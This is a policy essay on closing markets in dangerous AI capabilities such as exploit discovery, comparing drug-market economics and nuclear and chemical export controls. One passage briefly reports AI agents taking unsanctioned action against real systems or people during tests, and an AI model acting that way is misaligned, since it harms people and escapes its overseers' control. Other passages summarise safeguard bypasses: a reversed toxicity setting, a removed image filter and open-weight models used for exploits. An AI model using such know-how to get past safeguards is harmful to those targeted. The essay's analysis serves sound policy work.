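# Restricting markets in dangerous AI capabilities

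## What it means to close a market in an AI capability

An AI capability is something an AI system can do for its user, such as translating a contract, designing a molecule or finding the errors in a program. Most trade in capabilities raises no concern, but a few capabilities help the buyer break into computer networks, make biological weapons or produce fake intimate images of real people. Governments and the companies that build AI models try to keep these from most buyers through measures such as criminal law, export licences and company rules about who may become a customer. The market in a capability includes every way of obtaining it from somebody else, whether by buying access, downloading the model or hiring a person who uses it. That market is closed to the extent that people outside a permitted group cannot obtain the capability reliably at a price they would pay.

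Finding exploitable software flaws is a useful first case. A flaw is exploitable when an attacker can use it to make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as hand over passwords, and a working method of doing this is called an exploit. Software makers and attackers search for flaws in the same way, and differ only in whether they then repair them or use them to break in. A capability like this, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, is usually called dual use. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the developer Anthropic limited its model Mythos Preview to around 50 organisations because it judged the risk of misuse too high for general release. Those organisations included the Linux Foundation, which hosts the core of the Linux operating system, and some maintainers of that code had begun to experiment with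 the model.

### Four routes to one capability

Before AI, buying hacking skill meant hiring someone who had it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the scarcity of skilled people protected most targets, because attackers saved their experts for valuable ones and used crude, generic attacks on the rest. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, weaken this protection because an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply can profit from a small success rate. Buyers can also still hire someone, who may now use a model to do the work. OpenAI allows members of its programme for cyber defenders, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, to use its models in managed services and customer work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).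 Their clients benefit from the models without holding an account, and a criminal contractor could sell the same kind of service.

A buyer can also do the work himself through hosted access, using a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a start-up's technology chief and a security hobbyist, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He gave it some code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others as bad or worse. Two hours later he had a flaw that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He reported it, and the project that maintains the code patched it. Justicz had joined OpenAI's defender programme by uploading a photo of his driving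 licence, and he spent about $5,000 in total to find several exploits.

The third route is to download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone. The developer can no longer control who runs the model or what they use it for. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model did much worse than the leading US models at attacking software, but its safeguards did not stop testers from using it to develop exploits.

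Finally, accounts can be resold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a shadow market in discounted access to leading models, which serves customers shut out by the developers' prices or regional rules. The developers' terms of service forbid such resale, and some resellers make false claims to customers about which model they are supplying.

A rule that blocks one of these routes will send some buyers to another, so a restriction's effect depends on the whole market and cannot be judged from one seller's conduct.

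### The supply chain and who can refuse a buyer

All four routes draw on the same supply chain, which runs from chips through training, weights, hosting and use to harm. Different people can turn a customer away at each step.

Training and running large models requires specialised chips. The maker or distributor of these chips can refuse to sell to a buyer, and a government can compel the refusal through an export control, which requires a licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The United States imposed one on AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) observe in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that many chip sellers and cloud companies probably already run know-your-customer checks, which establish who the buyer is, to comply with the US list of restricted foreign parties. Governments could extend those checks to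 other likely misusers.

A cloud company can decline to rent out its machines for training. The developer can leave the capability out of the product. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. This approach is less promising for software flaws, because the ability to find them is hard to separate from the ability to read and write code.

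The developer then decides what happens to the weights. If it publishes them, nobody can refuse anyone access, because a buyer can pick a more permissive host or run the model on his own machine. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could also switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by removing a few lines of code. If the developer keeps the weights, buyers can also be refused at the hosting step. This step offers more control than any other in the chain, because a host sees who is paying and what they ask for, and can block answers, keep logs and close accounts.

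Using an AI capability can require software around the model as well as the model itself. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine weaknesses in a target program and had a very small model look for them. With a full pipeline of handcrafted tools, the model found all nine. Without the handcrafted parts, it found none when the researchers required a crash as proof, and two when they accepted a pointer to the right line of code. They conclude that restricting the model is necessary but insufficient, because much of the capability lies in the surrounding software. Suppliers of that software could in principle refuse customers too, but some of it is already free, such as RAPTOR, an open-source framework that the security firm Forescout used to find four previously unknown flaws.

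For some capabilities, suppliers of physical inputs can also refuse to sell. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery model, ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and obtained a list of over 40,000 toxins. Anyone who wanted to use that list would still need precursor chemicals and somebody to synthesise the compound, and suppliers can turn them away. Someone with a working exploit needs little more than an internet connection, so by the time harm occurs no seller is left to refuse, and the response falls to the people who repair systems and prosecute offenders.

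### When a restriction is worth what it costs

Most people who want a dual-use capability want it for decent reasons, so refusing buyers also blocks legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell proposed a way to weigh this tradeoff in 2023, before models could do most of what now causes alarm. Their cases were toxin prediction, harmful images and spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to the victim. Their "Misuse Chain" has three stages: someone acquires the capabilities needed for a harmful act, the act causes damage through some channel, and consequences follow for the perpetrator and the victim. A society can intervene at any stage. With fake intimate images, it can stop image generators from producing them, stop platforms from spreading them, or punish the people who make them.

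The authors prefer the later stages where these suffice. Someone who intervenes late knows more about what the user did and why, whereas a restriction on the capability catches whole classes of use at once. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary for a wider audience, they give the example of a rule against any output about violence, which would also prevent a model from analysing a novel. They call the exchange of lost use for prevented misuse the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and express it as a product of two ratios:

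Tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total benefit of the legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is the product of two ratios. The first is the share of misuses that the intervention catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. The second is how much the intervention reduces the harm of a misuse it catches divided by how much it reduces the benefit of a legitimate use it catches.

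Suppose a hosted model receives 10 malicious requests for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and each malicious request does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The value ratio is 0.5. A filter that stops 80 per cent of the malicious requests and 5 per cent of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 16 if every blocked customer gives up. The product is 8, so the filter prevents eight units of harm for each unit of benefit it destroys. Now suppose that nineteen in twenty of the blocked attackers get the same help from an open-weight model, while the blocked legitimate users still give up. The product falls to 0.4, and the filter destroys more benefit than it prevents harm. The result is very sensitive to what blocked buyers do next, which is likely to be the quantity policymakers know least about.

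Nobody can fill in the formula with much confidence, so the qualitative version is probably more useful. Anderljung and Hazell hold that restricting a capability is most clearly warranted when later interventions do not work well enough, when the harm from misuse is large, and when the restriction can spare legitimate users. Toxin design fits the first two conditions well, because it is very hard to protect a population against a chemical attack. The case for restricting an application built to undress people in photographs is even easier to make, because it has hardly any legitimate use.

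Software flaws are a harder case. Repair works, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw on a machine whose owner has installed the patch, but it is less clear that repair keeps pace with discovery. *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, from ITPro, cites Google figures from October 2026 showing that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities had more than doubled since January, with a similar rise in the number that attackers exploited. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, remarked in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". Restrictions are also hard to target, because a request for the best ways into a network reads the same from a criminal as from the network's own security staff. Some developers therefore now sell their strongest cyber models only to customers whose identity and purpose they have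 checked. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds the same difficulty between states, because allied defenders need the same capabilities that justify restriction. On the 2023 test, the reason to restrict flaw discovery is mainly to gain time for repairs, so the case weakens if nobody makes them.

### Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes

A legislature that decides to act must still choose what to forbid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 127 prohibitions from the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions by their target. What the enforcer must do depends on the target. The examples below apply this scheme to software flaws.

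| Target of the ban | Example | What the enforcer must do | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Nobody may release a model that can write working exploits unaided | Test models before release | 24 |
| Use | Nobody may use a model to enter a network without permission | Police people's conduct | 90 |
| Outcome | Nobody may cause a hospital's systems to fail, by whatever means | Collect incident reports and assign liability | 13 |

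Use bans are the familiar kind. American law already punishes unauthorised access to a computer network with up to ten years in prison, whatever tools the intruder had. But a use ban leaves the market open, because anyone may acquire the capability and the law applies only when a buyer does something forbidden with it. Outcome bans apply even later, once harm has occurred, although they can cover harm that nobody intended, which Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse leaves out. Such unintended harm is now a practical concern. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, and two developers each described agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests. A seller could not have prevented these incidents by refusing malicious customers, because none were involved.

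Only capability bans act before the sale, and they are the weakest prohibitions in the collection. About a fifth are binding, compared with about half of the use bans. Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. No prohibition in the collection sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a tester would not know what counted as failing, and none covers offensive cyber capability. Fifty-six per cent of the prohibitions specify no way to detect a breach. Of those that do, only 14 per cent, or about eight of all 127 prohibitions, identify a monitor other than the regulated party.

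These counts come from a working paper with data to 30 July 2026, which omits defence law as well as the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The study also counts sections of text, which measures how much a government has written more than how strictly it regulates. Still, the pattern suggests that these governments have mostly regulated customers' behaviour and left developers to decide whether to sell.

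### How to tell whether a restriction works

A restriction can be judged by how it changes the price of the capability, the number and quality of sellers, the delay before outsiders get it, the kinds of people it keeps out and, ultimately, the amount of harm. These effects are more informative than whether the trade has ended entirely, which is too strict a test.

A measure of how hard a capability is to obtain should include the buyer's time and the risks of fraud and punishment, as well as the money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared pairs of models on security tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An effective restriction makes the unrestricted route more expensive,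 but for tasks at this level that route is cheaper, and only the newest capabilities are still scarce.

Counting sellers requires a standard of quality, because a bad product can be worthless to an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports Forescout's tests of commercial, open and underground models, which give a rough count. In 2025, 55 per cent of the models failed basic vulnerability research and 93 per cent failed to develop an exploit. A year later, all of them managed the research and half could produce a working exploit on their own. The number of suppliers has grown quickly by that standard, but it remains small by the standard of the best restricted models.

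Delay is useful only if people use the time well. AISI rightly describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A six-month lag does a lot of good if software makers use it to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

Who a restriction keeps out matters at least as much as how many. An identity check may deter a teenager but barely inconvenience an intelligence service, which can build its own tools. It may also keep out people who should have access. Fernholz reports complaints from security professionals that restrictions hamper their work while attackers use open-weight models stripped of their safeguards.

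Market restrictions are meant to reduce harm, but the harm they avoid is the hardest quantity to observe because measuring it requires a comparison with attacks that did not happen. The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities cannot be used to measure this, because that number also rises when defenders search harder. Exploited vulnerabilities are a closer measure, but we cannot infer from their increase how many there would have been without the restrictions.

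A restriction can therefore do good even if much of the trade continues. Anderljung and Hazell argue that although some determined people would train their own toxin models, it is still better for fewer people to be able to cause harm. How much better depends on who those remaining people are. If 700 of 1,000 would-be attackers give up and the other 300 get a worse tool six months later, the damage should fall substantially, unless those 300 would have caused most of it anyway.

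## How a ban changes price, supply and spending

A ban makes selling riskier, so sellers raise their prices to cover the risk, and some buyers stop buying. Economists have studied how many stop, and the burden enforcement places on everyone else, mostly by looking at the illegal drug trade. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) sets out a model of this process intended to apply to any good or service a government outlaws.

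### How sellers pass on the risk

Suppose a good costs c per unit to produce and deliver when the trade is legal. With many competing sellers, its price is also c. The government then bans the good and punishes the sellers. With probability p the police catch a seller with a given unit, confiscate it and impose a penalty worth F, including the monetary value of any prison time. The seller may also spend A per unit on staying hidden, which includes the expense of working in small, inconspicuous premises and of doing without courts to enforce contracts.

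For each unit he prepares, the seller pays c + A for certain and expects to lose another pF in penalties. He collects the price only on the share of units, 1 − p, that reaches a buyer. Competition pushes the price to the level at which he just breaks even:

price × (1 − p) = c + A + pF

price = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

If sellers spend nothing on hiding, the price is (c + pF) / (1 − p). If c = 100, F = 200 and the police catch one unit in five, the price is 140 / 0.8 = 175. Of the 75 added by the ban, 25 covers confiscated goods and 50 covers penalties. If the police catch two units in five, the price is 180 / 0.6 = 300. Doubling the risk more than doubles the markup, from 75 to 200, because the seller must recover the cost of more lost units from fewer sales.

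Sellers break even only on average. At a price of 300, a seller who escapes makes 200 on each unit and one who is caught loses 300. Tougher enforcement therefore makes the successful sellers richer, and Becker and colleagues attribute much of the corruption and violence in the drug trade to these profits. Sellers also respond to tougher enforcement by spending more on hiding, which lowers p again, so doubling enforcement may not double the risk.

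### When buyers spend more on less

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one per cent. Demand is inelastic if this figure is below one and elastic if it is above one. The table shows the example, assuming that buyers buy 1,000 units at the lower price and the elasticity stays constant.

| Elasticity | Units sold at 175 | Units sold at 300 | Total spending at 175 | Total spending at 300 | Change in spending |
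|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 764 | 175,000 | 229,000 | up 31% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 340 | 175,000 | 102,000 | down 42% |

Because sellers only break even, everything buyers spend covers production, hiding, lost goods and compensation for punishment. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, doubling the risk of capture cuts consumption by about a quarter and draws nearly a third more resources into the trade. The government's costs also rise faster when demand is inelastic, because the number of sellers to find and imprison shrinks slowly.

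This leads to the authors' most striking result. Removing one unit from the market changes total spending by an amount that depends on the elasticity e:

change in spending from selling one unit more = price × (1 − 1/e)

At e = 0.5 this equals minus the price, so selling one unit fewer raises total spending by the price of a unit. The reduction is worthwhile only if the unit's net harm exceeded its price. Since the buyer valued the unit at its price, the harm to other people must be more than twice what the buyer was willing to pay. When demand is inelastic, banning a good whose use has a small net benefit to society does more harm than good, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. A tax avoids this drawback because the extra spending becomes public revenue.

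Becker and colleagues still allow for a ban when the good's social value is negative, meaning that it harms others more than it benefits the user. If that value is negative enough, preventing a sale is worth more than the resources wasted in doing so. They put the central estimate of elasticity for illegal drugs at about one-half, but warn that no reliable estimates exist.

### What enforcement did to drug prices

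Prohibition raises prices. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) note in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* that a courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. The price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the way from Colombia to Miami.

The evidence that extra enforcement raises prices further is much weaker. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price of cocaine was only a quarter as high. Smuggling and dealing may have become more efficient over the same period, so enforcement could still have kept the price higher than it would otherwise have been.

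Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, tried to separate these influences. They used records of undercover cocaine purchases by the US Drug Enforcement Administration between 1983 and 1996 to test whether prices rose in states where arrests and imprisonment rose. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes in each year. They estimate that tougher punishment between 1985 and 1996 left cocaine prices 5 to 15 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. If the elasticity is one, consumption fell by about the same percentage. The number of drug prisoners grew roughly fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000, and Kuziemko and Levitt doubt that the expansion was worth its cost.

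Even this modest estimate is fragile. The undercover purchases were not a random sample, and the price series gave nonsensical results unless the authors dropped the most extreme observations. Arrests also rise when the drug trade grows, so they are an imperfect measure of police effort. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014) reviews the few available studies and finds little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, by Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, argues that in theory enforcement can even lower prices in some markets, because violent dealers impose costs on their rivals and removing them reduces costs for the dealers who remain.

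Sudden shocks to supply have had larger effects. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved. The price returned to its old level within four months, and admissions had mostly risen back to theirs within eighteen. A temporary shortage can save lives, and if an AI capability is most dangerous for only a short period, a delay of some months may achieve most of what a government wants.

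### Goods that cost almost nothing to copy

Drug dealers sell a physical good that they must replace after a seizure and that their customers must keep buying. Neither is true of a copied AI model, so the price effects measured for drugs do not apply directly. The formula still helps to show which pressures remain.

A dealer who loses a kilogram of cocaine has to buy another, but a seller who loses a copy of a model can make another almost for free. Setting c to zero in the example lowers one price from 175 to 50 and the other from 300 to 133, with only the penalty and the cost of hiding still holding them up. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, compensation for physical danger made up 33 per cent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 per cent and seizures 8 to 11 per cent. Someone who sells files anonymously online faces little physical danger and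 loses little to seizure, so over 40 per cent of the cocaine price has no close counterpart in that trade.

The penalty per unit, F, is also smaller when a seller has many customers, because a court sends him to prison once, however many copies he has sold. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of a smuggler who wants $5 million a year to compensate for his risks and a street dealer who wants $50,000. The smuggler moves 500 kilograms, which adds $10 to the price of a gram, while the dealer sells half a kilogram, which adds $100. By the same arithmetic, a hacker who wanted $5 million for his risks would add $500,000 to the price of each of ten commissioned jobs, but only $50 to each of 100,000 downloads. Punishment should therefore raise the price of hired hackers far more than the price of a mass-market tool.

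Hosted access is closer to a physical good, because somebody must pay for the computing time each answer uses. Becker and colleagues' economic model also fits the original developers less well than it fits people who sell copies. It assumes that every unit costs the same to produce, whereas a leading AI model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy. A ban might barely change the price of an existing model but discourage a company from training the next one, since it could no longer recover its investment through open sales.

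Free release weakens the mechanism further. Someone who publishes weights anonymously and asks for nothing in return has no sales income to lose, and the police may never find him. The only burdens left fall on the user. Becker and colleagues include these in the "full price", which is the money price plus the inconvenience and possible punishment buyers face. For a downloaded model, the full price includes suitable hardware, the skill to set it up and any legal risk in using it. Measures that increase these burdens have an advantage over those that raise the money price. Caulkins and Reuter observe that time spent searching for a supplier discourages use without adding to anyone's revenue.

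### When a few purchases do most of the harm

The model treats the units sold as interchangeable, which is a poor assumption when a few buyers could do most of the damage. Suppose an attack tool has 1,000 buyers, five of whom would each cause $10 million of damage and the rest $1,000 each. The price rise in the example removes 236 buyers at an elasticity of 0.5. If all of them come from the less harmful group, sales fall by 24 per cent but total damage falls by less than 0.5 per cent.

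This is a real risk where attackers are after money, because a gang that expects a large ransom will pay a price that stops a curious student. The risk is less clear where attackers want to kill. A lone attacker with little money may be among the first to give up, and the ban would then prevent much more damage than the fall in sales suggests. In both cases, the number of sales is a poor guide to how much damage the ban prevents.

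Large harms make it easier to meet the model's condition for a ban. Practical help with building a biological weapon has so little legitimate value outside a small group of specialists, and could do so much harm, that a ban could be justified even if demand is very inelastic. Finding software flaws is different because most people who want to do it are trying to repair them. If an additional sale still does more good than harm on average, and demand is inelastic, the model counts against a general ban. The case for restriction is stronger if defenders can buy vetted access, which is hosted access sold after a check on the customer's identity and purpose. The remaining demand then comes from a more dangerous group, although that group still includes some honest people who failed the check or never applied.

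### Substitutes

How far sales fall also depends on what else buyers can use. Demand for one seller's version of a capability can be very elastic even when demand for the capability as a whole is not. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of AI models through a single interface. Its customers can set one model as a fallback for another. If a government or developer restricts only one of two similar models, that model's sales may collapse while use of the capability barely changes.

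There is little direct evidence on the elasticity of demand for AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, finds that models priced 10 per cent lower get only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This would make demand for AI far less elastic than demand for cocaine, but the figure comes from comparing different models, and the more expensive ones are often better, so it does not show what customers would do if the price of the same model rose. OpenRouter's customers are also buying a legal service, and their willingness to pay may be very different from a criminal's.

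Drug suppliers have replaced one another repeatedly. Caulkins and Reuter report that four different regions had each been the main source of American heroin at some time in the previous 25 years. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that state limits on medicines containing methamphetamine ingredients reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent. But closing laboratories reduces supply only if other producers do not fully replace their output. The new producers can also be harder to police than the old ones. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that similar controls did not clearly suppress the market in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated, and that organised crime and foreign nationals came to play a growing role.

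### Fraud among anonymous sellers

A buyer in an illicit market cannot sue a seller who cheats him, and often does not know who the seller is. The AI resellers examined in *Real Money, Fake Models* are an example. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The researchers bought access from three popular services, sent each model a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 models tested, 11 failed this identity check. Two services appeared to be selling GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as OpenAI's GPT-5.

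The check was right 96 per cent of the time on models the researchers had set up themselves, but it is not proof. Ordinary buyers would find the deception much harder to spot. One service seemed to have replaced GPT-4o-mini with a cheaper model that scored almost as well on advanced science questions, 43 per cent against 45. The gap was obvious only on competition mathematics, where the cheaper model scored 3 per cent and the real one 14.

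Fraud works like an additional price increase. If 11 in 24 purchases are fakes, a buyer who keeps trying until he gets the real thing pays for about 1.85 purchases on average. This assumes that he can recognise a fake. A buyer can test an exploit on his own computer, but he may need months of laboratory work to learn that instructions for making a pathogen are wrong. Fraud should therefore protect society better against biological misuse than against hacking. The audited services resold ordinary models, and their customers included many academic researchers, so the rate of fraud among sellers of dangerous capabilities could be quite different.

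### Why thin markets are easier to suppress

A market is thin when it has few buyers and sellers. They have trouble finding each other, other people are more likely to disapprove of an uncommon trade, and the police can concentrate on a few targets. Caulkins and Reuter explain how the police lose this advantage as the market grows. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows only fivefold, the risk to each seller halves. Prices then fall, which attracts more buyers. In most models, growth becomes hard to stop once use of a drug reaches only a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level.

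LSD and cocaine illustrate the difference. Caulkins and Reuter cite a credible account that imprisoning a few key producers dried up the supply of LSD around 2001. By comparison, an American metropolitan area of a million people had roughly 3,300 retail cocaine sellers. A large police operation might arrest a few hundred of them, and others could easily take their place. Caulkins and Reuter acknowledge that their case for acting early rests mostly on deduction, because nobody can measure the price of a drug in a market that never formed.

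The market for the newest AI capabilities starts out thin because only a few developers can produce them. More ordinary capabilities, such as the exploit writing that Forescout found in many models, may already be too widespread to suppress easily. Drug use typically takes months or years to spread from a small group to a mass market, which gives the authorities some chance to notice and respond. But a developer that publishes its model's weights can turn a market with one supplier into one with thousands of potential suppliers within a day.

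## What restrictions on nuclear, chemical, encryption and spyware trade achieved

Governments were restricting trade in dangerous technology long before AI. Restrictions on nuclear equipment, chemical weapons, encryption software and spyware have had very different results. Much of the difference seems to come from what the buyer had to obtain, how many sellers could supply it, how easily others could detect a breach, and how many people wanted the technology for legitimate reasons.

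### Nuclear equipment

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attribute the low odds of secret weapons programmes since the Cold War to the difficulty of acquiring this material and hiding the plants. Final assembly of a warhead needs only a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the material.

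The main nuclear suppliers began to coordinate their exports after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. Seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the following year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, circulates the group's rules in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

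The group keeps two lists. The "trigger list" covers goods designed specifically for nuclear use, and exporting them triggers IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. Since 1992, states that are not recognised nuclear powers have had to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities to buy these goods. The dual-use list covers industrial equipment that could also help a weapons programme. The rules are not legally binding, and each government decides on its own export licences. But when one member refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, who are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. This makes it harder for a refused buyer to buy from another supplier.

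The Nuclear Suppliers Group strengthened its rules mostly after they had failed. It was inactive from 1978 to 1991, while Iraq bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. The group adopted a dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may want it for a nuclear weapon.

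The second change came after the discovery of an illicit market run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he started as a buyer in the 1970s, acquiring centrifuge designs in Europe, some by theft, and recruiting foreign businesses to supply Pakistan. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Khan later used the same contacts to sell centrifuges, and eventually weapon designs, to other countries. He admitted that his main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea.

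Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Each had about 100 different components, so the network had to get roughly a million parts made. The finished plant could have produced enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries where businesses or other entities had supplied parts and equipment. Several of these countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and Hinderstein single out South Africa and Turkey, where membership made matters worse because companies could buy from other members with almost no checks on what the goods were for. Many suppliers did not know what they were making. Most of the equipment found in Libya had passed through Dubai, whose free trade zone imposed few controls.

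Khan was an unreliable supplier. According to IAEA inspectors, he first made Libya an offer in January 1984, but Libyan officials decided that the technology was too demanding for them. They bought information from him around 1990 and felt they had overpaid. Libya received its first 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and tested one successfully in 2000. Large shipments for the big order began in December 2002 but included none of the rotating parts. When Libya gave up its programme a year later, it had not enriched any uranium. Illicit sellers also have trouble proving that they are genuine, even to governments. When Iraq received an offer in 1990, its officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they later said never arrived.

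Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but Pakistan denied the accusations and the United States had other priorities there. In October 2003 the British and American governments had a ship called the BBC China diverted to Italy and seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed other parts from Turkey on the same ship. Pakistan gave Khan a conditional pardon and placed him under house arrest, and by mid-2006 it had prosecuted nobody. The inspectors also found that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, so governments can never be sure that they have recovered every copy.

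Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than have the industry to build them. Researchers disagree about how much credit supply controls deserve. At a Carnegie (2010) discussion, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright argued that countries rarely build nuclear programmes without outside help. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, disagrees after studying 21 centrifuge programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers it misguided to believe that only a few advanced countries can develop a weapon without imports, and that he thinks policymakers rely too much on restricting imports.

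Libya fits the first view better. It had money, almost twenty years and a willing seller in Khan, and still failed to build a bomb. But it had little industry, and a country with good engineers might have managed without Khan. Many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to, often because a powerful ally promised to defend them. The controls probably delayed weaker states by years and did much less to stop capable ones.

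Governments have also made exceptions to the controls for political reasons. In 2008 the suppliers agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group, although India had kept its weapons and remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe this as a general problem, in which the major powers that enforcement depends on are tempted to supply friendly countries and overlook their violations.

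### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are much easier to make than nuclear weapons. Making them takes ingredients, some equipment and a competent chemist. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, and so many companies sell them that a small group of exporters could not cut off the supply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, bans members from developing, producing, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Members must also outlaw the same conduct by people on their territory. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons.

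The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts monitored chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A member country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas but is also used in inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals with large commercial markets, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Companies report production above set quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit their plants. The rules are strictest for chemicals with little legitimate demand, so most of the chemical industry can carry on much as before.

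The convention eliminated almost all the world's known chemical weapons, and none of the other three restrictions achieved anything comparable. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023 while inspectors watched.

The convention has worked less well against governments that lie. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the organisation later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and had dropped chlorine several times. Chlorine isn't on any of the schedules, because cities worldwide use it to clean their water. Using it as a weapon still breaches the convention, but inspectors can't detect preparations for a chlorine attack from how much a country has bought.

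Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are designed to find arsenals and have little chance of finding the few grams a poisoner needs. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. North Korea has never joined the convention, but Russia had, and in September 2017 it announced that it had destroyed its entire stockpile. Six months later someone put Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied the accusation.

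Private groups have found chemical weapons harder to make than states have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The cult had trained chemists, a great deal of money and its own plant, but the sarin it used was impure. For most would-be attackers, the chemistry has probably been as big an obstacle as the law.

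### What major powers are willing to give up

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. If they are right, governments are unlikely to give up AI capabilities that provide a unique military advantage. Chemical disarmament is an important test of this pessimistic argument.

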